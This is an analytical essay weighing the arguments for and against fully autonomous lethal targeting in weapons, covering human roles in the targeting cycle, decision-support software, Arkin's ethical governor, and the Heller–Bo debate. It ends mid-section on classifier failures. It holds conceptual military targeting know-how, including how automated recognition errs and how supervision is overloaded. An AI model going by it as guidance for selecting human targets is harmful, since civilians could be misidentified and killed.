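# Fully autonomous lethal targeting: the case for, the case against, and whether shared human-machine targeting does better

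## Human and machine roles in selecting a target

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Ships have carried automatic guns to defend against incoming missiles for decades, and since the early 1990s an Israeli drone called the Harpy has been able to search for radar stations and dive into them unaided. Advances in image recognition could allow autonomous weapons to attack vehicles and individual people too, in places where civilians live. Governments, armed forces, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than ten years about how much of the decision to kill should be left to a machine.

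Definitions of an autonomous weapon differ. The US Department of Defense defines it as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", and includes weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that some people even class landmines as autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The US directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not cover mines.

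It helps to specify how the target is chosen as well as which weapon is used. In fully autonomous targeting, no person approves the particular target before the weapon attacks it. In shared targeting, a person and a machine both contribute to the decision to attack a particular target.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher, parked behind a farmhouse a few kilometres from a front line. NATO doctrine divides the work of attacking it into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. The fifth phase contains a shorter cycle that soldiers call find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Ekelhof (2018) drew on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe this process in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, and she warns that the phases overlap and often run backwards. Put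 simply, the truck passes through seven steps.

Software can find possible targets by scanning hours of drone video, or by comparing phone signals and movements, and flagging whatever fits a pattern. An analyst can do the same, but more slowly. People decide beforehand what to look for. In a NATO campaign, for example, governments approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ground forces, and commanders narrow them down.

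**Identifying the object.** The long tubes on the truck could be rockets or irrigation pipes. An image classifier can label them and give a confidence score, and a person can check the label against other intelligence, which NATO staffs call vetting. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work, so this step is important. If nobody catches a wrong label here, every later judgement will be about the wrong object.

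**Judging whether the target is lawful.** The law of war has a rule of distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so they may attack a truck carrying rockets but not one carrying pipes. A machine can match an object against a stored profile. Whether that amounts to the judgement the law requires is one of the main disputes, because a soldier who has just surrendered is no longer a lawful target but still looks much like one. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may rely on machines for parts of such judgements, and that the law limits how far they may do so.

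**Weighing civilian harm.** The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander might reasonably strike a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, even if one farmer is working nearby. The same strike would be very hard to defend if the launcher had run out of rockets and twenty people were sheltering in a nearby house. Software has long helped estimate collateral damage (Ekelhof mentions a program called DCiDE), but the commander still has to weigh the estimate against the value of the target.

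A third rule, the duty to take precautions, applies at every step. Attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as waiting an hour until the family has driven away or choosing a smaller warhead. The duty continues after approval, so if children walk into the yard while the weapon is in the air, a person or a machine has to notice and call off the attack.

In a planned NATO attack, staff officers review the target several times, and a board with legal and political advisers presents it to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends it. Some of the analysis behind this decision takes months. A crew defending itself against an incoming missile has no time for such a review, so the nearest thing to approval is the decision to switch the weapon on.

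**Striking.** A machine can carry out the entire strike. Many weapons use terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Because a person chose the target, terminal guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous.

To assess the result of a strike, software can compare images taken before and after it. Establishing who was in a building that was hit may still require people on the ground, because harm to civilians is not always visible from the air. Any figure for how often targeting goes wrong depends on how well this assessment was done.

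### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers describe three roles for humans in targeting decisions. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz set them out in a think-tank report, which Popular Science summarised in *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*.

With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only what a person has approved. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on its target and explodes), worked this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators did most of the piloting and gave up control only for the final dive.

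With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks without approval while a person supervises and can stop it. The standard examples are automatic missile defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can find, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself. In Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, the supervisor can stop *future* firing, which may be too late to prevent the first mistake.

In an *out-of-the-loop* system, no human takes part after launch. The usual example is the Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours and attack any radar that matches its instructions.

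Supervised weapons fit the earlier definitions of both fully autonomous and shared targeting. Nobody approves the particular target, so the targeting is fully autonomous. But a supervisor who has time to understand and stop an attack contributes to the decision, and to that extent the targeting is shared.

These labels are convenient but can badly mislead. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies Phalanx as *out* of the loop, on the ground that no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. Both classifications are defensible, because one depends on whether a human has a way to stop the system and the other on whether a human could do so in time.

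The human's role in using a single weapon can also change with a setting or an order. The American Patriot missile battery has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort.

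Officers also count as "in the loop" no matter how carefully they review the targets they approve. If software sends an officer a stream of recommendations with a few seconds for each, the officer may approve them all without examining any. Blanchard and Bruun describe operators in this position as passive approvers, and argue that the software is then effectively an autonomous weapon.

The label "out of the loop" can obscure a good deal of human control. Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, points out that the Harpy attacks only within an area and a band of radio frequencies that a person selected before launch. He considers its behaviour predictable for that reason, but concedes that it could still cause collateral damage. Both points seem right, because an operator can largely predict from these limits what the Harpy will attack, but not who will be standing beside the radar.

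US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but that selection can be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones get there. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers what it finds.

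Official statements do not make the human role clear. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and others keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a much looser standard. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That same month a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But the targeting doctrine the US military revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

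### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Much of the AI now in military use does not fire weapons. Decision-support software proposes or ranks targets but leaves the attack to a person. Blanchard and Bruun compare these systems with autonomous weapons, and the differences they find affect almost everything else in the debate.

An autonomous weapon operates late in the targeting process, when the mission is under way, and carries out a decision that people made in general terms beforehand. A decision-support system can be used at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to checking the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will attack him unless something intervenes, but the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it.

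The safeguards for autonomous weapons are mostly limits on target type, area and duration, together with a way to stop the attack. For decision-support systems, the important safeguard is the user's ability to challenge or ignore a bad recommendation. The legal concern with autonomous weapons is that the user judges distinction and proportionality before activation, and that judgement can become outdated if the weapon roams for hours. A user of decision support makes the judgement at the time of the attack, but relies on information assembled by the software. The duty to review new weapons for lawfulness plainly covers autonomous weapons, but it may not cover all decision-support software.

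The human check on decision support is weaker than it first appears, because an officer can reject a bad proposal but cannot consider a possibility that the software filtered out. The boundary between the two categories also depends on the equipment. Some experimental programmes connect the software to fire control, so that it aims the weapon automatically and leaves the user only the last step.

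People who work with machine advice can go wrong in two opposite ways.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice because one trusts its output over one's own judgement. For example, an analyst might accept the label "rocket launcher" when the picture clearly shows irrigation pipes.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For example, an analyst might dismiss a correct warning that there are people in a farmhouse because the software raised a false alarm the week before.

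Training that reduces one of these problems may worsen the other. For example, operators who are taught to distrust the software will probably reject some of its good warnings along with the bad ones.

### Three positions, and what "better" could mean

Advocates of fully autonomous targeting think armed forces should be allowed to use weapons that select and attack targets on their own, within limits set by commanders and under the existing law of war. Many expect such weapons to attack faster, more accurately and more lawfully than soldiers. The revised US doctrine leans toward this view, stating that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

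Critics of autonomous weapons argue that they are unlawful, that they are wrong in themselves, or that they create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a new treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The Turkish outlet Anews reported the coalition's position when UN talks in November 2026 ended with two more years of discussion ahead.

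A third group wants people and machines to share the decision. Some would let software only suggest targets, while others would let a weapon fire unless a supervisor objects. Many appeal to "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power to decide on an attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, used this group's language in June 2026 when he promised AI agents for commanders "while keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

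All three groups claim to offer better decisions, but "better" could mean fewer civilians killed, more valid targets hit, closer compliance with the law, a person who can answer for each attack, or more speed. These goals can conflict, and meeting one does not guarantee another. A commander who demands near-certainty before every strike will probably kill fewer civilians but let more rocket launchers escape. The legality of an attack depends on what the attacker expected and checked beforehand, so the number of people killed does not by itself show whether the attack was lawful. Making a named officer responsible for every strike does not necessarily make the strikes more accurate.

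Whether software reduces mistakes can depend on whether one counts them per strike or in total. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a month and 10 are mistakes. New software then halves the error rate to 5 percent and lets the same staff strike 400 targets a month. Each strike is more reliable, but the number of mistaken strikes doubles to 20. Blanchard and Bruun raise a version of this worry about decision-support systems, arguing that faster decisions can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period and leave less time to discover that civilians are there.

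## Arguments for letting weapons select and attack targets on their own

People who want to allow fully autonomous targeting make two kinds of argument. Some think machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, so fewer civilians would die. Others think an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. The second argument could succeed even if the weapons killed more civilians, so the two should be assessed separately.

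An argument for more automation may also fail to justify full autonomy. If a machine that warns, aims or vetoes would bring the same benefit while a person still approves each target, that benefit is not a reason to remove the person.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known humanitarian case. In a printed debate, Arkin called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". His argument goes roughly like this:

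1. Soldiers break the laws of war partly because they are frightened, angry or frustrated.
2. Engineers can build a machine that has none of these emotions and that carries the laws of war in its controls.
3. On some missions, such a machine would break the law less often than soldiers do.
4. Armies should use whichever means of fighting kills the fewest civilians.

Armies should therefore use these machines on those missions once the machines exist. Arkin (2016), in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, says there could be a moral imperative to use them. He compares this to the position Human Rights Watch has taken on precision-guided munitions in cities. The standard is how well soldiers perform, so a machine that sometimes killed the wrong person would still meet it if soldiers did so more often.

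Arkin also drew up a design with four parts, which he lists in an abstract reprinted in FoAM's *robot ethics*. The first suppresses unlawful actions after the robot has planned them. The second builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviour from the start. The third uses something like emotion (Arkin's team demonstrated a form of guilt) to change the robot's behaviour after a violation. The fourth shows operators what they will be responsible for if they deploy the robot. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of this fourth part, for use before a mission.

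*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes in detail the "ethical governor", the part of the system that suppresses unlawful actions. In the earlier example of the truck behind the farmhouse, the robot's planning software labels the truck a rocket launcher and proposes to fire. The governor, a separate module, intercepts the proposal and checks it against a stored set of constraints. Each constraint is written in propositional logic or in deontic logic, the logic of what is required, permitted and forbidden. One constraint might amount to "if a hospital is inside the blast radius, do not fire". If the proposed attack would break a constraint, the governor intervenes, warns the operator of the possible violation, and notifies the planning software, which can then look for another way to carry out the mission.

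According to the science writer Paul Hyman, the system would also send military lawyers a message for later review. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

The governor checks only a description of the world, which may be wrong. If the planning software has mistaken a farmer's irrigation pipes for rockets, the attack satisfies every constraint and kills the farmer. Most of the difficulty is in producing an accurate description, and the rules do not help with that. Proportionality is even harder, because no limit on civilian deaths a programmer sets in advance will suit every target.

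The premise about emotion only partly supports autonomy. Remote control already removes the most dangerous kind of fear, because a drone pilot in another country is not afraid that the people on his screen will shoot him. He can still be angry, bored or exhausted, and a machine would have an advantage there.

Arkin's governor would also work on a weapon that a person aims, because it is a veto and could block a soldier's unlawful shot as easily as a robot's. His design therefore supports adding a veto to human decisions at least as strongly as it supports handing those decisions to machines.

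Arkin's claims are narrower than people often assume. He would restrict these weapons to high-intensity war between states and to specialised missions with what he calls bounded morality, where the machine has to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. These missions differ in whom the machine is likely to encounter. Almost anyone who enters a demilitarised zone has ignored a fence and a warning sign, but a room in a contested town may contain a family, a wounded fighter and a man trying to surrender.

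### Heller's idealised soldier

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), starts from the soldier. He thinks nearly every critic compares the machine with someone who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning, and that no such person goes to war. His argument has four premises:

1. An army may use an autonomous weapon for a task if it would follow the law at least as well as the soldiers who would otherwise do that task.
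2. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and training does little to change this.
3. Much of the law of war depends on visible facts, which machines can learn to recognise.
4. Machines will keep improving and soldiers mostly will not.

Heller concludes that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do in many situations, and that anyone who still objects to using them then is accepting more civilian deaths.

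He supports the second premise with many experiments. Fleming and colleagues gave American military cadets brief glimpses of men holding guns or ordinary objects such as a drill. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often if they had just seen Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Witt and Brockmole found that students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. When Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious in a shooting exercise, the officers' errors almost doubled, and they shot about one in five of the surrendering suspects.

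Exhaustion is just as bad. In one study, 59 percent of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Lieberman and colleagues put Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep and found that their mental performance fell more than it would have if they were drunk. Heller adds that the US Army and Canada's defence department have looked for ways to train such biases out of people, with discouraging results.

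The third premise is more original. Heller argues that the law does not require soldiers to read intentions, which answers the common objection that a machine cannot recognise surrender because it cannot read them. A soldier surrenders by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by waving a white flag, and a ship does so by ceasing fire and lowering its flag. A man who wants to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. Similarly, a soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking.

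This is a good answer for wars between uniformed armies. It works less well where fighters dress like everyone else, and Heller partly concedes this. In a Human Rights Watch example he discusses, two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to show that they are toys, Heller accepts that a human would be better at recognising play. He then changes the example so that the soldier is a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and the boys are fifteen. In that version, it is much less clear that the children are safer with the human.

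Heller also concedes that machines will be poor at judging proportionality in some environments. He accepts Michael Schmitt's view that machines are unlikely to robustly assess a strike's military advantage in the near future, though he doubts that soldiers do this well either. Civilian harm is seldom an issue for a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles or submarines far from any civilian vessel.

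His evidence about machines is much thinner than his evidence about people. He cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy as evidence that software can recognise uniforms. He cites a commercial security product that recognises certain weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty as evidence that it can tell guns from toys. Recognition software has improved since, but its accuracy on clean photographs is still a poor guide to how well it would recognise a muddy man through smoke from a moving camera.

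Even if a system really were 95 percent accurate, that might not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 20 of them are fighters. A system that classifies 95 percent of each group correctly would flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so most of those flagged would be civilians. Heller could correctly reply that a soldier with the same error rates would do as badly. But the example shows how accurate a weapon must be before anyone could sensibly let it search a populated area unsupervised.

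There is also a mismatch in the argument, because soldiers look worst in the setting where machines are furthest behind. Most of the vivid experiments involve snap decisions at close range. In a follow-up article, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) says that machines may take decades to match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and may never do so. He expects them to do better much sooner in the air and at sea.

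Heller has some evidence from air defence. Operators of the Patriot missile system misjudged aircraft more often when misleading information reached them early, because they held on to their first impression. In a simulation of a ship under threat, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. These two studies probably support his case more than the shooting experiments do, because they concern work that a machine might soon do better than people.

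### Bo's reply

Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, thinks Heller makes the wrong comparison. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) points out that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, and that Britain's defence ministry calls this its default approach. In her view, the useful question is how a given combination divides the work and what mistakes result.

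She also thinks the machine is subject to human failings, because people choose and label the training data and decide what counts as suspicious. If a programmer treats frequent changes of phone number as one sign that a man is a fighter, that assumption goes into every recommendation the software makes. The software replaces the soldier's prejudice with someone else's guess and applies it on a much larger scale.

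Nobody has agreed how many errors an autonomous weapon may make before it counts as indiscriminate. An accuracy figure based on one sample of data may not hold in a new town or against an enemy who has changed tactics. Statistics on how often people make targeting errors are also lacking, so Bo asks whether the error rates of weapons and people can be meaningfully compared.

Finally, she denies that an algorithm's output is a judgement. Distinction and proportionality require someone to evaluate a situation in context, which she thinks involves more than classifying objects.

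Heller replies that psychologists have measured human error well enough to show how likely soldiers are to make mistakes. Soldiers, too, face situations that nobody trained them for. A machine can rehearse far more situations than a person can, and its training does not need to recreate the fear of death, which no exercise can realistically do for humans. He also thinks some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons as a direct replacement for soldiers, citing Ukraine as an example.

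The cited New York Times passage is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it seems. It describes a quadcopter that flew itself at a man after locking on to him, but a person may have chosen the man. In that case, the quadcopter used only terminal guidance, meaning it steered itself to a target a person had selected.

Bo's strongest objection is about measurement. Laboratory error rates show that soldiers are fallible, but not how many civilians a trained unit would kill on a particular mission. Without that number, neither supporters nor critics of autonomous weapons can show whether the weapons would kill more or fewer.

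Bo's point about judgement matters more for the law than for the victims, because the law looks at what the attacker considered beforehand. If machines killed fewer civilians, it would be strange to reject them only because classification is not judgement. Heller asks what difference it makes to a dead civilian whether an error was predictable, and Bo gives no good answer.

She is clearly right that there are more than two options. Heller ends his discussion of teams by saying that people should be in the loop if autonomous weapons are untrustworthy and out of it if the weapons are trustworthy. But trustworthiness comes in degrees. Suppose a weapon picks the right target 95 times in 100. A supervisor who stops three of the five bad attacks and wrongly blocks one good one is probably worth having, but one who stops none of the bad attacks and blocks ten good ones is not. An army can't tell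 from the weapon's reliability which kind of supervisor it will get.

Heller would keep people involved by having them make decisions before the fighting starts, an approach the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Heller expects them to reason better than a soldier under fire or an operator watching a screen, because they would be rested, informed and not rushed.

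Certifying weapons in advance is Heller's most practical idea, and armies should do it whatever else they decide. But certification can only cover the conditions that testers thought of, and any flaw they miss will be in every copy of the weapon, whereas mistakes vary somewhat from soldier to soldier. An army could also certify a weapon in advance and still have a person approve its targets later. To rule out that approval, Heller must also show that late human checks do more harm than good, which depends on how people respond to machine advice and needs separate evidence.

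### Better one day, or better now?

Arkin and Heller are both more cautious in detail than they sound in summary. Routledge, the publisher of Arkin's 2009 book, describes the first steps towards robots that outperform soldiers ethically as "within reach in the future". The summary of Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014) still left open whether robots could follow the law as well as soldiers. In HuffPost's *How can we improve the act of killing?*, he spoke of a "hope" that depended on appropriate design and use. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design when he handed it over.

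Heller has become more cautious. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers ever had or ever would. By 2025 he said this prediction could prove wrong, most likely because the technology never gets good enough. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and says he would happily join the campaign against killer robots if the machines failed.

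The claim that autonomous weapons could be better than soldiers is a reason to fund research and testing, and perhaps a reason not to ban the whole category forever, but it does not justify sending a present-day weapon into a town. To show that a machine is better now, a state would have to compare it with soldiers on the same mission and with the same information, and count both the civilians attacked and the fighters missed. Neither Arkin's demonstrations nor Heller's argument from psychology provides such a comparison.

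Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further than either of them, arguing that autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war once they pass a certain level of sophistication. This follows fairly directly if weapons can reach that level, but whether they can is disputed.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous targeting is unethical, but in *Robots and respect* he concedes that the case for it in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have admitted. Missile defence is the clearest example, and the main argument for autonomy there is speed.

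### Attacks too fast for a person

Some attacks arrive before a person can understand them and respond, so a crew that waits for someone to approve each shot will be hit. Armed forces are entitled to defend themselves with weapons that respond in time, which means some weapons must be able to fire without a person approving each target.

If a missile travelling at 800 metres per second appears over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship, it will arrive in 25 seconds. In that time the crew has to detect it, decide what it is, choose a weapon and fire early enough for a second attempt. One officer might manage this for one missile, but not for eight arriving together from two directions.

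Heller expects much of war to become combat between machines, too fast for people to monitor, let alone control. American writers call this prospect "hyperwar" and Chinese writers call it "battlefield singularity". Heller can quote opponents of autonomous weapons in support, including Sparrow, who wrote in 2007 that decisions about survival would often have to be made faster than a human could make them.

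The argument is very strong for defending ships against missiles. An incoming missile has nobody in it, and software can recognise it by its speed and course, which is far easier than recognising a combatant by his behaviour. The crew cannot choose when the attack comes, and delay could kill everyone aboard. An officer can decide in advance when to switch the system on and which part of the sky it should cover. Navies have used such weapons for decades, which shows that they are feasible.

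The main danger is that the system will attack something that is not a missile. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. A fully automatic system could make the same mistake, so even for missile defense, the case for autonomy is strongest where civilian aircraft are absent or easy to exclude.

Most of these conditions do not hold when the target is a person. An attacker hunting fighters in a village can usually choose when to strike. If he waits ten minutes to check who is in the house, a fighter may escape. That is a military loss, but it seldom means that anyone on his own side will die in the next half minute. Recognizing the target is also much harder, and the delay is useful because the attacker may learn that the man with the long object is a farmer.

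Some cases fall in between. A launcher about to fire on a town may leave only a minute to act, and soldiers in an ambush have less. These cases justify fast weapons, and perhaps software that prepares the target before anyone asks for it. They justify attacking without human approval only if a person could not give it in time. A force would have to show this for the specific type of mission, not just cite the general speed of modern war.

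Armies also create some of the speed themselves. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that as autonomous systems spread and governments commit to buying more of them, it becomes harder to arrange for people to keep pace. If two armies each automate because the other has done so, both can truthfully say they had no time for human approval. That explains why neither wants to stop first, but it does not make either army's targeting more accurate.

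### Jammed radios and too many weapons

A weapon that needs human approval before it attacks depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Supporters of autonomy argue that jamming would make such a drone useless when the fighting is hardest, so it should be able to select and attack targets without approval.

The strength of the argument from jamming depends on what "carry on" means. If the signal disappears ten seconds before impact, after an operator has marked the truck, terminal guidance can finish the attack. If it disappears before anyone has found a truck, the drone could turn back, wait in a safe area, or look for a target by itself. Only the last of these is fully autonomous targeting, and jamming is an argument for it only if the mission is important enough and the drone is good enough at recognising targets without help.

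That second requirement is hard to meet. The Harpy meets a version of it because a radar station's transmissions identify it as a target. A truck emits no signal that reveals its cargo, and the enemy can build decoys or park beside civilian vehicles. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if children walk near the target, so this argument supports giving weapons the most independence when nobody can correct a mistake. Jamming is common in current wars and has created strong demand for terminal guidance, but most of that demand is for help in reaching a target that a person has already picked.

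A simpler argument is that one person cannot approve everything that a large group of weapons might attack. If 40 drones each report a possible target every ten minutes, their operator gets four reports a minute and has 15 seconds for each. Heller thinks it will be cognitively impossible for people to control the targeting of swarms. He notes that Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, also expects human decisions to be too slow when several aircraft choose targets at once.

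The arithmetic is sound, but the army could respond in several ways. It could assign four operators, which gives each of them a minute per report. It could also have the software discard weak reports, let a person approve a compact group of vehicles together, or launch fewer drones. Each option has drawbacks, and a force short of trained people may not have four operators to assign. Still, the argument establishes only that one person cannot supervise 40 drones properly, and a further argument is needed to conclude that nobody should supervise them.

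Heller takes that step because he thinks supervision mostly fails anyway. People are bad at monitoring screens, and they make errors when they suddenly have to switch from idle monitoring to a hard decision. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found similar problems in their study of automated air defences, but they want international law to require the conditions that make human control meaningful. Evidence that supervisors are overloaded doesn't settle which view is right, because that depends on whether the unsupervised weapon would be accurate enough. For most targets other than missiles and radars, nobody has shown that it would be.

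### Soldiers' lives and rivals who ignore a ban

One argument is based on what commanders owe their own troops. If a machine can do a dangerous job as well as a soldier, it seems wrong to send the soldier. Autonomous weapons can do some dangerous jobs, the argument continues, so commanders should use them for those jobs.

Much of this argument applies to uncrewed weapons in general. A remotely piloted drone also spares a soldier from entering the house where the sniper is. Autonomy adds protection where remote control does not work, or where the operator would have to be close enough to the front for the enemy to find and shell him. That added protection is real, but it is smaller than the protection gained by sending any machine instead of a soldier.

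The argument also depends on the words "equally well". Protecting soldiers does not cancel the duty to take precautions for civilians, and a weapon that saved two soldiers by misidentifying ten farmers would have shifted the danger to people who never agreed to bear it. A machine could in principle make civilians safer too. Heller suggests that it would wait longer than a soldier before firing because it has no instinct for self-preservation. That benefit is plausible when a man might be reaching for a gun, but it depends on commanders being willing to lose the machine. They may be less willing if it is expensive or if they have few of them.

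Saving soldiers' lives may also make it easier for a democracy to go to war, because it would expect few casualties. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, although he thinks it applies to most weapons of the past century.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the permissibility of autonomous weapons on the basis of just war theory rather than lives saved. In that theory, the rights of individuals are not simply added together. They note that earlier defenders had argued from consequences, and they deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. If they are right, an army may be entitled to use some autonomous weapons even where it has no duty to do so. This is easier to establish than Arkin's moral imperative, but it leaves open which weapons are accurate enough.

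The last argument is that law-abiding states should reject a ban because it would bind only the states that obey it. Other states would refuse to sign or build the weapons secretly, and law-abiding states would then face fast, numerous machines without any of their own. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a response to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, likewise stressed the implications for national security.

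The worry is reasonable, because a treaty might not include some of the armed forces that matter most. *Lethal Algorithms* (Joseph, 2025) reports a count by the monitoring project Automated Decision Research in which 129 states supported negotiating a binding treaty and 12 opposed doing so, including the United States, Russia and India. Cheating would also be hard to detect. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that does not may be a few lines of code or a switch.

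But the argument would count against almost any arms treaty, and states have found some of those worth having even though some countries break them or never join. It is also a little awkward coming from governments that oppose negotiations, since their refusal is part of why a ban would be unequal.

More importantly, an enemy's use of autonomous weapons does not show which weapons a country needs in response. A defender facing a swarm of drones needs something that can shoot them down very quickly. This is again missile defence, with smaller targets, and a treaty could allow it. The defender does not necessarily need a machine that decides for itself which people in a town are fighters. To justify such a machine, supporters would have to show that it gives a military advantage even if the enemy's machines keep making mistakes, and that it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

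## Arguments against letting weapons select and attack targets on their own

Some objections to autonomous weapons are about the mistakes machines make, and most of these would no longer apply if the machines became good enough. Other objections would apply even to a machine that chose its targets as well as the best soldier. Critics often raise both kinds together, but the two support different conclusions. Poor performance is a reason to keep today's weapons away from civilians, but not to ban them permanently. An objection of principle could justify a permanent ban, but critics who raise one have to explain why an army should reject a weapon that kills fewer innocent people.

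### Distinction and proportionality

Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition argue that machines understand context too poorly to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian deaths against military gains. Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman made a similar case in 2013, as Renic and Schwarz (2023) note in *Crimes of Dispassion*. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that the law of war requires people to make these judgments, and that they cannot hand this duty over to a weapon.

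A man walking past a farmhouse with a rifle could be a fighter, a policeman or a hunter. Uniforms would help, but Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, points out that in most current wars an attacker can often recognise fighters only by interpreting what they do (Heyns, 2017).

He is even more doubtful about proportionality. Lawyers explain that rule in terms of "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable commander would do, which are hard to translate into code. The value of a target also changes during a battle. A bridge may be very valuable when enemy tanks are about to cross it but have almost no value once they have all crossed.

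Some defenders reply that a commander can judge proportionality before launch and leave the machine to find the target. This works for a five-minute flight, but if the weapon circles for six hours, the commander's judgement may be out of date by the time it strikes.

Heyns agrees with Heller that a ground robot, because it has no life to lose, could wait longer than a soldier before firing, even until someone shot at it. He also expects machines to become able to carry out more missions lawfully.

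His best observation is that an autonomous weapon used where there are no civilians does not have to distinguish them from combatants, because the person who chose the area has already done so. Killing no civilians there is therefore poor evidence of how the weapon would perform in a town, though it does show that an army can obey the law with a fairly simple weapon if it chooses the area well.

Writers also disagree about how good the machine must be. Many ask only that it match an average soldier. Heyns wants a stricter standard, partly because soldiers are usually judged by other soldiers, who tend to forgive mistakes in battle, and he does not want machines judged as leniently. But a stricter standard can lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians on a certain type of mission, a machine would kill eight, and the standard allows five, then rejecting the machine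 means two more deaths per mission. A strict standard still makes some sense as a margin for error, since nobody can measure either rate that precisely.

### Failures that tests miss

An image classifier learns from examples and can make serious errors on pictures that differ from them. Paddy Walker, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, warns that even slightly unfamiliar data will confound an autonomous weapon. A weapon that learned to recognise rocket launchers from summer footage might do well in every test but mistake tractors for launchers and attack them once it snows. Engineers can update the software as conditions in the war change, but each update alters the software that testers approved.

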